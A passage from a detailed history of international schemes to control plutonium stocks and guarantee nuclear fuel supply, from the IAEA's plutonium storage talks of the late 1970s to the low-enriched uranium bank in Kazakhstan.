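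A government could therefore build up several tonnes of plutonium in full view of inspectors without breaking any promise. If it then decided to make weapons, it would already have done the slowest part of the work. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium, so one tonne is enough for about 125. Inspectors would probably notice if a government seized its own stockpile, but other countries would have little time to respond. Stocks in many places would also attract thieves. Kupp (1983), in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, called separated plutonium in a bottle or canister an "easy target".

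The agency's director general set up a small staff group in June 1976 to study whether to begin using Article XII.A.5. The group provisionally concluded that the time might have come. It wanted a system that treated all states alike and regulated the release of plutonium for domestic use as well as export. It thought the states that produced, used and supplied the material should design the system together. The group found that the agency could afford a plutonium store but was unlikely to pay for one out of its own resources.

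### The expert group and its three problems

The director general convened the expert group on International Plutonium Storage in December 1978. Any IAEA member could join, and most countries with advanced nuclear programmes did, according to *International Plutonium Storage* (Turrentine, 1983), an account from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The experts started by assuming that states would deposit all separated plutonium beyond what they currently needed for reactors, fuel production and research. According to Berkhout, they were then held up by the questions of how to define "excess", where to put the stores, and when to release the material.

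Japan's later policy shows why the definition of "excess" mattered. JAEA's *プルトニウム平和利用の取組*, a survey of Japanese measures on the peaceful use of plutonium, describes the country's guiding principle as holding no plutonium without a purpose. At the end of 2017 Japan had 47 tonnes, the most of any state without nuclear weapons, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2019), a Japanese policy institute. If plutonium with a planned use does not count as excess, a country can own 47 tonnes and have nothing to deposit. A stricter definition would count as necessary only what reactors could use within, say, the next three years, but somebody would have to judge whether a government's reactor plans were realistic.

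The obvious sites for a store were the reprocessing plants, since moving plutonium exposes it to theft. Hansard's *Plutonium storage* records that when the energy minister John Moore was asked in Parliament whether Britain would host a store, he replied that Britain expected to store only plutonium from its own reprocessing plants. The host government could still seize the plutonium no matter who controlled the store, as the consultants of 1946 had admitted about their own scheme.

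### Three rules for giving plutonium back

The group of experts spent three years on a single scheme. In early 1982 some developing countries proposed a looser one, Alternative B, and three other countries responded with Alternative A, which was stricter than the original. The experts finished in October 1982, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1982* (1983). *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983) reports that they sent all three schemes to the Board of Governors without recommending any.

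The main dispute was whether the agency could withhold plutonium if it doubted that the owner would use it peacefully. In a hypothetical case, a state has three tonnes in an agency store and asks for one tonne to fuel a breeder reactor that is still under construction, is behind schedule and will not need fuel for six years. The table compares the strictest and loosest schemes, as Berkhout describes them, with the wording of the Statute. Alternative A lay between these two schemes.

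| | Strictest scheme | Statute as written | Loosest scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency controls | All plutonium stocks, continuously | Whatever the owner does not need for research or for reactors it has named | Excess stocks that owners choose to register |
| What the owner must provide | A statement of use showing how it will use the plutonium for legitimate peaceful purposes | A request for a permitted use | A request |
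| What the agency can do | Assess the statement before it releases anything | Return the material "promptly"; the text does not settle who judges the need | Return the material immediately |
| Outcome of the example | Probably a refusal or a smaller amount, since the reactor does not need the fuel yet | Open to argument | The state gets its tonne at once |

The Statute doesn't clearly settle this example because both sides could cite it. The state would say that it had named a reactor "under construction", as the text allows. The agency could reply that plutonium with no use for six years is excess by any sensible standard, and that the agency would have to demand the tonne back as soon as it delivered it. The James Martin Center puts a normal working stock at one to three years' throughput, which would favour the agency, but the Statute gives no such figure.

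An honest government might also make this request. Breeder projects often ran late, and a fuel factory needs some plutonium in advance. A rule strict enough to stop a government planning a bomb would sometimes block an honest one whose project was delayed.

### Why governments adopted none of them

The director general asked the Board to let the study continue, but the Board did not agree. According to Berkhout's summary, European and other governments argued that international safeguards and national guards were enough, and that greater security would not make up for their loss of sovereignty. Owners of plutonium had the most to lose. A utility that had paid for reprocessing would have needed the agency's permission to use its own fuel, and India's recent experience at Tarapur was not encouraging.

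The countries behind the stricter scheme presumably had the opposite fear. Under automatic release, a state could deposit its plutonium, gain a good reputation for doing so, and withdraw everything as soon as it decided to build weapons. Such a store might even make matters worse by giving a national stockpile the agency's approval.

It was also unclear what a store would add for plutonium that inspectors were already counting. Moore described the proposals to Parliament as "an extension of existing IAEA safeguards". That overstated the loosest version, a voluntary register with immediate return, which would have changed little except the paperwork.

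Advocates of custody argued that safeguards were not enough, because inspectors report a diversion after it has happened, while a custodian can ask what the plutonium is for before releasing it. Under a strict release rule, a government planning a bomb would have to seize the store openly or give a false statement of use that others could check against a real reactor. *International consensus sought on plutonium storage*, a summary of the case for custody, argued that placing only the excess under international control would reduce the danger without hampering civilian programmes. Another study from the period, *International custody of plutonium stocks*, presented an agreement on plutonium as a first step towards wider international rules for all activities that produce or process weapons-usable material.

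This answer works for the strict scheme, but the promise not to hamper civilian programmes depends on the agency never refusing an honest request, and owners could not know in advance whether it would refuse one.

The revolt of the developing countries, after three years of work on one scheme, does not by itself explain why the talks ended. Few of those countries had much plutonium to store, and the countries that did could have gone ahead without them. *Managing Atoms through International Regime* (Takeda 2023), a study of Japanese, American and British archives, suggests why the countries with plutonium did not. Takeda regards the storage plan as the closest that governments came to international control of civilian nuclear energy in this period. Japan at first worked hard on compromises, in Vienna and with the United States and Britain. After Washington moved towards permitting Japan and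 Western Europe to use plutonium under bilateral agreements, Japan lost its enthusiasm for the plan and made little effort to accommodate the developing countries.

American officials had disagreed for years over whether to let Japan reprocess American-supplied fuel. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2017), a collection of declassified documents, shows that some officials under Carter already favored it, while others warned that Japan would accumulate far more plutonium than its reactors could use. Permission became official policy under President Reagan. Japan could then get the permission it wanted from one friendly government, much as reactor buyers in the 1950s had preferred dealing with Washington to dealing with the agency.

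The danger also looked smaller by 1982 than it had in 1977. France had cancelled sales of reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the forecast of 46 reprocessing countries looked wrong. Large contracts signed in 1978 and 1979 showed that utilities could send their spent fuel to Britain or France. This reduced the number of places where plutonium would pile up, but not the amount.

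### Reporting stocks instead of moving them

Talks resumed in Vienna in 1992 among nine governments: Belgium, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. Disarmament after the Cold War was about to release plutonium from warheads, and civilian stocks had kept growing. Japan was the chief sponsor. According to Berkhout, Japan and other countries with growing stocks worried their programmes would come under suspicion and hoped more openness would help.

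The United States wanted more than openness and proposed a timetable for reducing civilian stocks, which the others rejected because they expected theirs to grow for years. It also proposed reporting highly enriched uranium, but the Europeans and Russians objected that the material was a valuable commodity and that information about stocks was commercially confidential.

In 1997 the nine governments agreed on guidelines for managing plutonium, which the IAEA published in March 1998 as INFCIRC/549. Each government publishes its plutonium policy and an annual figure for its holdings. The guidelines refer to balancing supply and demand "as soon as practical" and allow "reasonable working stocks", without specifying how large these may be. Before exporting plutonium, a government should consider how and when the recipient plans to use it. This is a mild version of the statement of use from the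 storage talks, but it covers only transfers between countries, not plutonium that stays at home.

The guidelines are voluntary, and nobody checks whether governments follow them. In 2018 the James Martin Center noted that the nine participating governments met for less than an hour a year. India, which separates plutonium for its breeder programme, has not joined.

The published figures at least show how little the guidelines have restrained the growth of stocks. Berkhout put the world's surplus of separated civilian plutonium at about 150 tonnes in 1997. Britain alone reported 133.5 tonnes at the end of 2016, including 23.2 tonnes that belonged to foreign customers and 4.4 tonnes from its former military stock. A later World Nuclear News article, *What to do with the UK's civil plutonium?*, gives the British total as 140 tonnes, the largest in the world. France's own stock grew by more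 than a tonne a year in the two decades to 2018, partly because 10 to 20% of the MOX fuel it made failed to meet commercial specifications.

Japan's 47 tonnes built up because its plans to burn plutonium fell years behind schedule, especially after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In 2018 only four Japanese reactors were using MOX fuel. That year Japan adopted a policy of minimising its stock, but it still intended to open a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho that could separate up to 8 tonnes a year. Japan reported its stock honestly each year, but it held enough plutonium for thousands of bombs.

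### Refusal and the willingness to deposit

A custodian restrains an owner only if it can refuse to return the plutonium. But an owner free to keep its plutonium at home will consider that risk before depositing any, and a government with doubtful plans has the strongest reason to stay out. A strict voluntary store would therefore hold mainly plutonium from states that nobody worried about. A lenient store might attract more deposits, but it would return them even to a government with doubtful plans. Compulsory deposit would avoid this problem, but states would first have to agree to it, and the same governments would object.

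Legal ownership does not help either if the owner cannot refuse to let others use the material. The Euratom treaty makes the fissile material in its member states the property of the community, but gives whoever possesses it an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's other provisions. In practice, European holders of plutonium have been as free to use it as holders elsewhere.

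Britain and France ended up as custodians of other countries' plutonium. They reprocessed foreign spent fuel, stored the plutonium, and accepted the principle that they should return it, as MOX fuel, only once the customer had a timetable for using it. The customers had wanted to get rid of spent fuel rather than deposit plutonium, which was already abroad by the time the question of its return arose. The James Martin Center has suggested placing these foreign-owned stocks under the control of the IAEA, which would have to approve any withdrawal. This would be easier than collecting plutonium from a state's own territory, since the owners gave up physical possession long ago.

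The agency's staff had noticed the same opportunity in 1977. They wrote that many countries would be "very eager" to join an arrangement that took their spent fuel away permanently. But they expected a store for spent fuel to cost at least ten times as much as one for plutonium and to meet strong public opposition. A parallel expert group on spent fuel, which also reported in 1982, found no short-term demand for an international arrangement.

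## Fuel guarantees and shared enrichment plants proposed from 2003 to 2011

After the Committee on Assurances of Supply suspended its work in 1987, governments paid little attention to fuel banks for fifteen years. Discoveries in Iran and Libya revived the subject. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors then learned that Iran had been developing centrifuges in secret since the 1980s. In 2003 Libya gave up a covert weapons programme. Its centrifuges came from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. Khan had also supplied Iran and North Korea.

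The export rules of the 1970s were based on the assumption that a few governments could stop enrichment from spreading by agreeing not to sell the technology, but Khan had evaded those rules. In February 2004 President Bush called on the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. The group never agreed to this ban and in 2011 settled for a list of criteria that buyers must meet.

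Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, wanted restrictions that would also bind countries that already had enrichment or reprocessing plants. In September 2003 he suggested that states use weapon-usable material in civilian programmes only under multilateral control, with an assured supply of fuel in return. By 2006 he was calling for national enrichment and reprocessing plants to be converted to multilateral operation, according to Scoop's *UN Atomic Chief Calls For Multilateral Facility To Supply Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2006).

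Fuel was not scarce when these proposals were made. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) put world enrichment capacity at 50 million SWU a year and demand at about 38 million. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) describes the debate as largely a response to the perceived risk that more countries would acquire enrichment technology. Worried customers had asked for fuel guarantees in the 1970s, but these offers came from suppliers who were worried themselves, and often went to customers who had no trouble buying fuel.

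### The expert group's options

Experts from 26 countries, whom ElBaradei had appointed in June 2004, wrote the 2005 report. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, led the group. The report arranged the options by how much each would change who owns enrichment plants.

| Option | How it would work | Main reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Promise by suppliers | Enrichment companies serve a customer that another supplier has refused | Someone must pay for idle capacity; a private firm's promise may not be credible |
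| Promise by a group of governments | Governments guarantee access, and the companies carry out their instructions | Negotiations would be difficult; suppliers keep their consent rights |
| IAEA guarantee | The agency owns a stock or has back-up agreements with suppliers | The Board must approve |
| Conversion of a national plant | Several countries take over an existing plant | Customers would need several plants in politically diverse countries |
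| New joint plant | Partners build and own it together | Know-how may spread; the market has no shortage to fill |

The experts thought the market already protected most buyers. Within a two-year period, for example, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. The experts recommended starting with long-term contracts and supply guarantees, and moving gradually towards shared plants.

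They were less sure what an IAEA guarantee would add. A customer would have to deal with the 35 governments on the Board "instead of one or a few". Pellaud later warned that an influential Board member that had refused to supply a country would do its utmost to stop the agency from stepping in. To limit this risk, Rautenbach proposed that the Board approve an entire supply scheme as a single project, with criteria fixed in advance, and leave the director general to apply them to each request.

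The group also rejected a compulsory ban on national plants for the time being, because it would change the bargain in Article IV of the NPT. The experts thought states without nuclear weapons might accept such a ban only if it applied to every state and followed further steps towards disarmament. Until then, customers would renounce enrichment voluntarily, at least while their supply contracts lasted.

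### Promises to supply and to license exports

In 2006 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States proposed that if one supplier failed to deliver, others would step in. A European diplomat told the Arms Control Association that overlapping assurances might convince customers they did not need to enrich uranium themselves.

*Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets out the procedure. If a government stops fuel deliveries because of a diplomatic quarrel, for example, the customer or the supplier can take the matter to the IAEA, which first rules out commercial and technical causes. The agency then checks that the customer meets safety and security standards, has no serious safeguards problems and is not pursuing "sensitive" fuel activities, a term the plan left undefined. The customer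 must also have an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. If the customer qualifies, the agency looks for another supplier and, if that fails, turns to a reserve of enriched uranium.

The six governments promised only that they would "endeavor to allow" exports and commit "in principle" not to oppose each other's. A customer would also have just four suppliers to choose from, because Germany, the Netherlands and Britain jointly control one company, Urenco, which needs the agreement of all three to sell to other countries. If one supplier refused, three would remain.

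The World Nuclear Association had proposed a firmer arrangement a month earlier, in which the remaining enrichment companies would replace a lost delivery in equal shares, although a company cannot export if its own government forbids it.

Britain proposed an "enrichment bond", later renamed the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, to deal with this problem directly. The supplier government would promise a customer in advance that it would approve exports. The IAEA would decide whether the customer still met the non-proliferation conditions, and the supplier would give up its right to refuse for any other reason. This promise addressed what customers feared more closely than the others on offer, since a political cut-off usually takes the form of a refused export licence. But it still depended on the supplier's willingness to honour it, because a legislature can pass a new law after its government has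 signed an agreement, as India had found at Tarapur.

### The Russian and American reserves

A country that can draw on a physical stock doesn't have to find a willing supplier, but the host country must still permit the export. Russia offered to keep 120 tonnes of LEU under safeguards at Angarsk in Siberia, to release it at the request of the IAEA's director general, and to guarantee export permission. Russia owns the stock and paid for it. The Board approved the arrangement in 2009 over the opposition of several developing countries, and the reserve opened in December 2010.

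The United States announced its reserve in September 2005, for states that "forego enrichment and reprocessing". The fuel would come from highly enriched uranium no longer needed for national security. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2011), diluting 17.4 tonnes would yield about 290 tonnes of LEU. About 230 tonnes would form what is now called the American Assured Fuel Supply, and the rest would pay for the work. Assuming dilution with natural uranium, the original material contained about 12.4 tonnes of uranium-235, enough for some 550 bombs, each using 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Eisenhower had hoped for this sort of transfer from military stocks to power stations, though the United States kept the material under its own control.

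A large reactor using 22.6 tonnes a year could run for about five years on the Russian stock and about ten on the American stock. Together, the two stocks would have met world demand in 2004 for roughly three weeks. They could supply one or two customers cut off for political reasons but would do almost nothing to relieve a general shortage.

The terms of access to the American reserve changed considerably. The U.S. Department of Energy (2013) invited applications on behalf of domestic and foreign users. According to the department's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024), applicants must show that they cannot get the fuel on the market and disclose any unresolved safeguards problems in the user's country. Applicants are not asked whether that country enriches uranium.

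A foreign user has to apply through an American person or company and obtain an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had refused to approve fuel for Tarapur. The reserve could therefore help a customer that Russia had cut off, but probably not one in a dispute with the United States. Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA, conceded that national control would reassure some countries but perhaps not others.

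Neither stock is ready to use in a reactor. The American stock is uranium hexafluoride enriched to 4.95%, stored at a Westinghouse site in South Carolina. A customer would have to find a company to make it into fuel assemblies of the right design. UNIDIR considered a bank of finished assemblies unrealistic because designs vary so much and keep changing. Japan objected to the six-country plan partly for this reason. It proposed that governments report each year what they could supply at every stage from natural uranium to finished fuel, so that the IAEA could match them with customers before deliveries failed.

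### Shared plants: Urenco and Eurodif

A customer that owns part of an enrichment plant has a stronger claim to its output than one that has only been promised supply. The expert group could study two operating examples, Urenco and Eurodif, both set up in the 1970s. Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, which is separate from the reserve, was closely modelled on Eurodif.

| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk centre |
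|---|---|---|---|
| Original partners | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Iran | Russia, Kazakhstan |
| Plants | One in each partner country, and later one in the United States | One, in France | None of its own at first; it contracts with the Russian plant at Angarsk |
| Who has the technology | All three partners | France | Russia |
| What partners get | Equal access to advances in centrifuges | Enriched uranium in proportion to their investment | Guaranteed enriched uranium or a share of profits |
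| Who is in charge | A joint committee of governments decides political questions; the company runs the business | France | Russia, which will keep at least 51% |

Urenco's founders wanted mainly to share the cost of developing centrifuges. Their governments also hoped that joint oversight would prevent proliferation. The governments avoided a politically awkward plant in Germany by building the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands. Since 1993 the company has designed plants in Britain, made centrifuges in the Netherlands and done centrifuge research in Germany. A partner that left could keep its plant running but would struggle to build new centrifuges on its own. This division of work is an obstacle to a state that wants to break away, and it does not depend on keeping secrets.

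Khan had already taken Urenco centrifuge designs to Pakistan. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor, where one of his jobs was to translate German centrifuge documents for the Dutch side. A purely national programme can also leak, but Khan had access to German designs in the Netherlands because the Urenco partners shared them.

Eurodif's partners never had the enrichment technology, so they could not have lost control of it. For this reason, the IAEA experts thought Eurodif was the better model for countries without enrichment experience and Urenco was suitable for those that already had it. Fuel guarantees are aimed at countries without enrichment, so this is a strong argument for sharing ownership of a plant but not its technology.

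However, the arrangement has drawbacks for the partners. When Eurodif had to replace its old plant with centrifuges, the foreign shareholders had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the technical risks. Italy, which had taken 23% of the output, built fewer reactors than planned and still had to pay for uranium it could not use. A shareholder's uranium also remains in the host country until the host lets it leave, a problem that Iran, another partner, later raised in its dispute over Eurodif.

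Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk in May 2007, and Ukraine joined later. The founding agreement denies foreign shareholders access to the enrichment technology. Ruchkin (2007), in *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply*, listed reducing proliferation and widening the use of nuclear energy, especially in countries new to it, among the centre's main aims. Russia sells reactors to such countries, so it had a commercial reason to offer them fuel.

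In 2007 Germany proposed removing the host government from the arrangement by having a country without enrichment hand over the administration of a piece of land to the IAEA. A group of interested governments would invite their industries to finance and run a plant there. Only the supplier would have access to the enrichment technology, and the IAEA would license the plant, inspect it and control its exports. The plant could sell to any country that met the Board's criteria, including one that wanted to develop enrichment itself.

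This would have given customers more independence than a plant in Russia or France. But Germany needed a politically stable host that had good infrastructure and would give up some of its sovereignty. The host could also physically seize the plant.

### Makers and buyers

Many developing countries objected that such schemes would permanently divide the world into countries that make nuclear fuel and countries that must buy it. They already blamed export controls for weakening their rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they feared that voluntarily giving up fuel production would become the expected standard. They also thought the nuclear-weapon states had done too little to disarm.

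The suspicion was reasonable. A German official, Joachim Wuermeling, said the six-country plan was meant to get countries "to refrain from developing" their own sensitive technology, according to Dawn's *Big powers moot N-fuel scheme*. In February 2006 the United States had launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which was to provide fuel services to developing countries that promised to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa then showed interest in acquiring enrichment capability. UNIDIR judged that the partnership had helped encourage such plans, because countries saw that they might soon lose the chance to join the suppliers.

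The sponsors replied that participation was voluntary and would leave every country's rights intact, and they changed their terms to match. The six-country plan was open only to countries without enrichment plants but did not require them to renounce the technology for good. When sixteen countries joined the United States in signing the partnership's principles in September 2007, the text no longer required members to forgo anything. Its stated aim was to create "a viable alternative to acquisition of sensitive fuel cycle technologies", and it included a statement that participants gave up no rights. The United States sought firmer promises in separate agreements with individual countries.

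The new wording resolved the legal objection but left the schemes with much less influence over whether a country enriched uranium. A country could accept the guarantee, build up its nuclear industry on imported fuel and decide to enrich later. The remaining entry conditions were also a problem because, as UNIDIR observed, a country that satisfied every imaginable condition could probably buy all the fuel it wanted on the open market. Looser conditions would attract the countries that might need help, including some whose intentions worried the suppliers.

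### What exists today

The American reserve still exists, and its current application form expires in August 2027, according to Class Weekly's *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program*. By May 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy had received one application, which the applicant withdrew as untimely before officials acted on it. The department said no disruption had ever been severe enough to justify using the reserve. Russia's reserve and enrichment centre also went into operation, but there is no public record of a country drawing on the reserve. The IAEA opened its own reserve in Kazakhstan.

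The Board endorsed Britain's export guarantee in March 2011, though no country is publicly known to have signed one. The six-country plan never became a binding agreement, and nobody built the international plant Germany proposed. Eurodif's old plant closed in 2012. Urenco has continued to grow, and its American plant can produce 4.3 million SWU a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Urenco USA produces first commercial LEU+ in New Mexico* (2026).

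Like insurance, the reserves may be useful even if no one draws on them. But the lack of withdrawals is not evidence that they would work in a crisis, or that any country gave up enrichment because of them.

Relations have meanwhile deteriorated between the United States and Russia, two of the six governments that had offered to stand in for each other as suppliers of enriched uranium. The World Nuclear Association reports that in 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium until the end of 2040, with limited waivers until January 2028. American utilities still depend largely on foreign enrichment, and the government has awarded $900 million to one company to expand capacity at home, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

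## The low-enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The reserve that the IAEA opened in Kazakhstan resembles Eisenhower's "bank" more closely than any of the agency's earlier arrangements did. The agency owns the uranium outright and stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, an industrial city in the country's north-east.

### A gift with conditions

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation led by the former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a stock of low-enriched uranium. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to NTI. NTI made the offer on condition that IAEA members contribute another $100 million and the Board of Governors approve the plan. It originally allowed two years. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that NTI then granted three one-year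 extensions. A pledge from Kuwait in March 2009 completed the $100 million.

| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NTI, with Buffett's money | $50 million |
| United States | About $49.5 million |
| European Union | Up to €25 million, or about $32 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $0.4 million, and the site |

These figures come from NucNet, a nuclear news agency, and from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. They add up to slightly more than the $150 million usually quoted, probably because the dollar value of the European pledge changed with the exchange rate.

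The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Opposition had softened since the previous year, when eight members voted against Russia's reserve at Angarsk, but none of those eight voted for the bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board.

It helped that the plan said a country could receive fuel from the bank without giving up its right to develop a national fuel cycle, and even that the bank would have no effect on that right. This wording was meant to reassure developing countries that suspected the bank's sponsors of wanting to restrict them. An American official told Horner that non-proliferation was the main aim for the United States, but that some other countries saw the bank simply as an insurance policy. Nunn presented the bank as an alternative to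 enrichment, but, as with the revised six-country plan, a state may use it and still enrich uranium.

### The host, the railway and the first deliveries

Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, formally offered a site in July 2011. Negotiations took about three and a half years. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, attributed their length to inexperience on both sides and to the agency's demands. The parties signed the host agreement in August 2015, and it took effect on 31 January 2017.

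Under the agreement published by the IAEA, Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the uranium, and it waives import and export restrictions on it in advance. The waiver is an improvement on the Russian and American reserves, which both depend on the host's permission to export. The agency pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan covers the store's heating, electricity and staff. The agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice. The first term ends in January 2027, and there is no public sign that either side gave notice in time to stop the renewal.

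Kazakhstan has promised not to obstruct exports, but it is landlocked, so the IAEA also needs transit rights through other countries. In June 2015 the agency signed a transit agreement with Russia, which promised to let the cargo through without interference or taxes. The railway to St Petersburg, the nearest seaport, is several thousand kilometres long. China signed a transit agreement in April 2017, giving the agency a second export route.

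The agency had expected the bank to be working by the end of 2014, but the storage facility opened in August 2017 and had no uranium until 2019. The agency signed purchase contracts with the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom in November 2018. World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank* that the agency kept the prices secret to avoid disturbing the market.

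Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and Kazatomprom's 28 on 10 December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). The French uranium travelled for more than four weeks, by truck to a port, by ship to Russia and by train to Oskemen. Kazatomprom had mined its uranium in Kazakhstan but had it enriched in Russia (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). All of the bank's uranium therefore passed through Russia, and Russia had enriched nearly half of it.

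### How a withdrawal would work

A government, not a power company, has to make the request. The IAEA sets these conditions:

- "Exceptional circumstances" affecting the availability or transfer of LEU have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The state has accepted full-scope safeguards in a comprehensive safeguards agreement.
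- In its latest annual report on safeguards, the agency concluded that the state had not diverted any declared material.
- The Board is not considering any problem with safeguards in that state.

The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board fixed the criteria in advance, much as Rautenbach had proposed, and does not vote on each customer. A hostile government could still try to get the Board to take up a safeguards complaint against the applicant, which would make the applicant ineligible while the matter stayed open.

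The criteria do not define "exceptional circumstances". An earlier draft covered disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations". Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, criticised this in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), pointing out that the agency does not know the terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to judge whether a buyer or seller has broken them. The final wording avoids the distinction but gives the director general little guidance. If a supplier said it had stopped deliveries over an unpaid bill, and the customer blamed politics, the director general would still have to decide whether the circumstances were exceptional.

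The state then signs a supply agreement. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for the plant that lost its supply, and it may not enrich, reprocess or re-export the material unless the agency agrees. The reprocessing restrictions also cover plutonium that forms in the fuel. Rauf considered these terms stricter than any national export controls.

The state must also pay before the uranium leaves the bank. NucNet describes the price as the market price at the time of supply, while the IAEA requires the full cost of restocking. The two would usually be close, but they could differ if prices rose before the agency bought the replacement. The bank does not protect a state from high prices, which are likely in the kind of shortage that would lead it to apply.

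After the customer pays, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train. Rauf expected the customer to take ownership at the plant gate, along with responsibility for transport and accidents. As with the Russian and American reserves, the customer must then find and pay a factory to turn the uranium hexafluoride into fuel. The factory converts it into uranium dioxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, loads the pellets into metal tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies that fit the customer's reactor.

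It is not entirely clear what consent rights the countries that supplied the bank have. ElBaradei wanted to buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose, so that the agency could pass it on without anyone's consent. Some supplier governments later wanted a say. The agency's staff objected, but the model supply agreement still makes deliveries subject to the agency's obligations to states that produced or processed the uranium. If France or Russia obtained a right of consent when the agency bought its stock, it could hold up a sale the director general had approved.

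### What 90 tonnes would cover

The IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, but the figure almost certainly refers to the uranium alone. *Kazakhstan approves an agreement with IAEA to create an LEU reserve* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2015) calculates that 60 cylinders of this type can hold about 93 tonnes of uranium. Uranium makes up about 68% of the compound's mass, so 90 tonnes of uranium corresponds to roughly 133 tonnes of hexafluoride. If the 90 tonnes included the fluorine, the cylinders would be only about two-thirds full, but the IAEA reports that all 60 arrived full.

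The bank could supply one 1,000-megawatt reactor using 22.6 tonnes a year for about four years, or four such reactors for one year. The IAEA estimates that the stock is enough for three reloads, which implies about 30 tonnes each. Filling the empty core of a new reactor would take roughly the entire stock.

The market provided more than 380 reloads a year when Rauf wrote. Three reloads are about 0.8% of that, or three days of world demand. A calculation based on enrichment gives a similar result. The agreement allows uranium of up to 4.95%, which takes about 7.1 SWU per kilogram to make from natural uranium with tails at 0.3%. The whole stock therefore contains at most

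90,000 kg × 7.1 SWU/kg ≈ 640,000 SWU

which is about 1% of the world's annual enrichment capacity, or four days' output.

### No known customers

No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. The Ulba plant confirmed some time ago that nobody had asked to, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. In May 2026 Al Bayan still gave the stock as 90 tonnes. In late 2026 the Kazakh news site BAQ.kz reported a meeting between Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and Kazakhstan's envoy, and described the bank as operating, without mentioning any withdrawal. These reports don't prove that there has been none, but the first withdrawal would be a major event for the agency, which would have strong reason to publicise it.

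Supporters would not see this as a failure, since an IAEA memo described the bank as "designed to be used rarely". The bank might even prevent cut-offs, because a supplier gains less from stopping deliveries if its customer can turn to Kazakhstan. Former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz saw another benefit, according to Al Bayan. With fuel available from the bank, a government that wants its own enrichment plant has to explain why it is spending so much on one.

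Sceptics think the bank solves a problem that the market had already solved. John Ritch, who then headed the World Nuclear Association, argued in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* that nobody had explained how governments would refuse fuel to a country that was keeping its commitments, but then supply it through the IAEA.

This objection leaves out part of the design. The governments on the Board gave up the decision on individual sales in 2010, and the agency already owns the uranium. The bank can therefore deliver to a customer that a supplier has refused, as long as that supplier has no consent rights over the stock. But Ritch was right that the situation is hard to imagine, because an eligible country would have to be in good standing with the inspectors and still be refused by every company that sells enrichment.

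Countries can also insure themselves by keeping their own reserves. Rauf estimated in 2015 that acquiring the bank's stock would cost at least $130 million, or about $1.4 million a tonne. At that price, a country with one reactor could have bought an extra year's uranium for about $33 million, a significant cost but small compared with that of building a reactor. The country could use the uranium without asking anyone's permission, and could have it made into the right fuel assemblies in advance. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan itself intends to keep stocks of finished assemblies at each of its future plants, for its own use only.

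The international bank's main advantage over national stocks is that one reserve can serve many countries, provided they do not all need it at once. It also keeps LEU out of countries that might later enrich it further.

### The fuel market since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the biggest shock to the nuclear fuel trade since the 1970s. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and it also usually made the fuel assemblies for Soviet-designed reactors. This seemed the likely time for fuel banks to matter, if they ever would.

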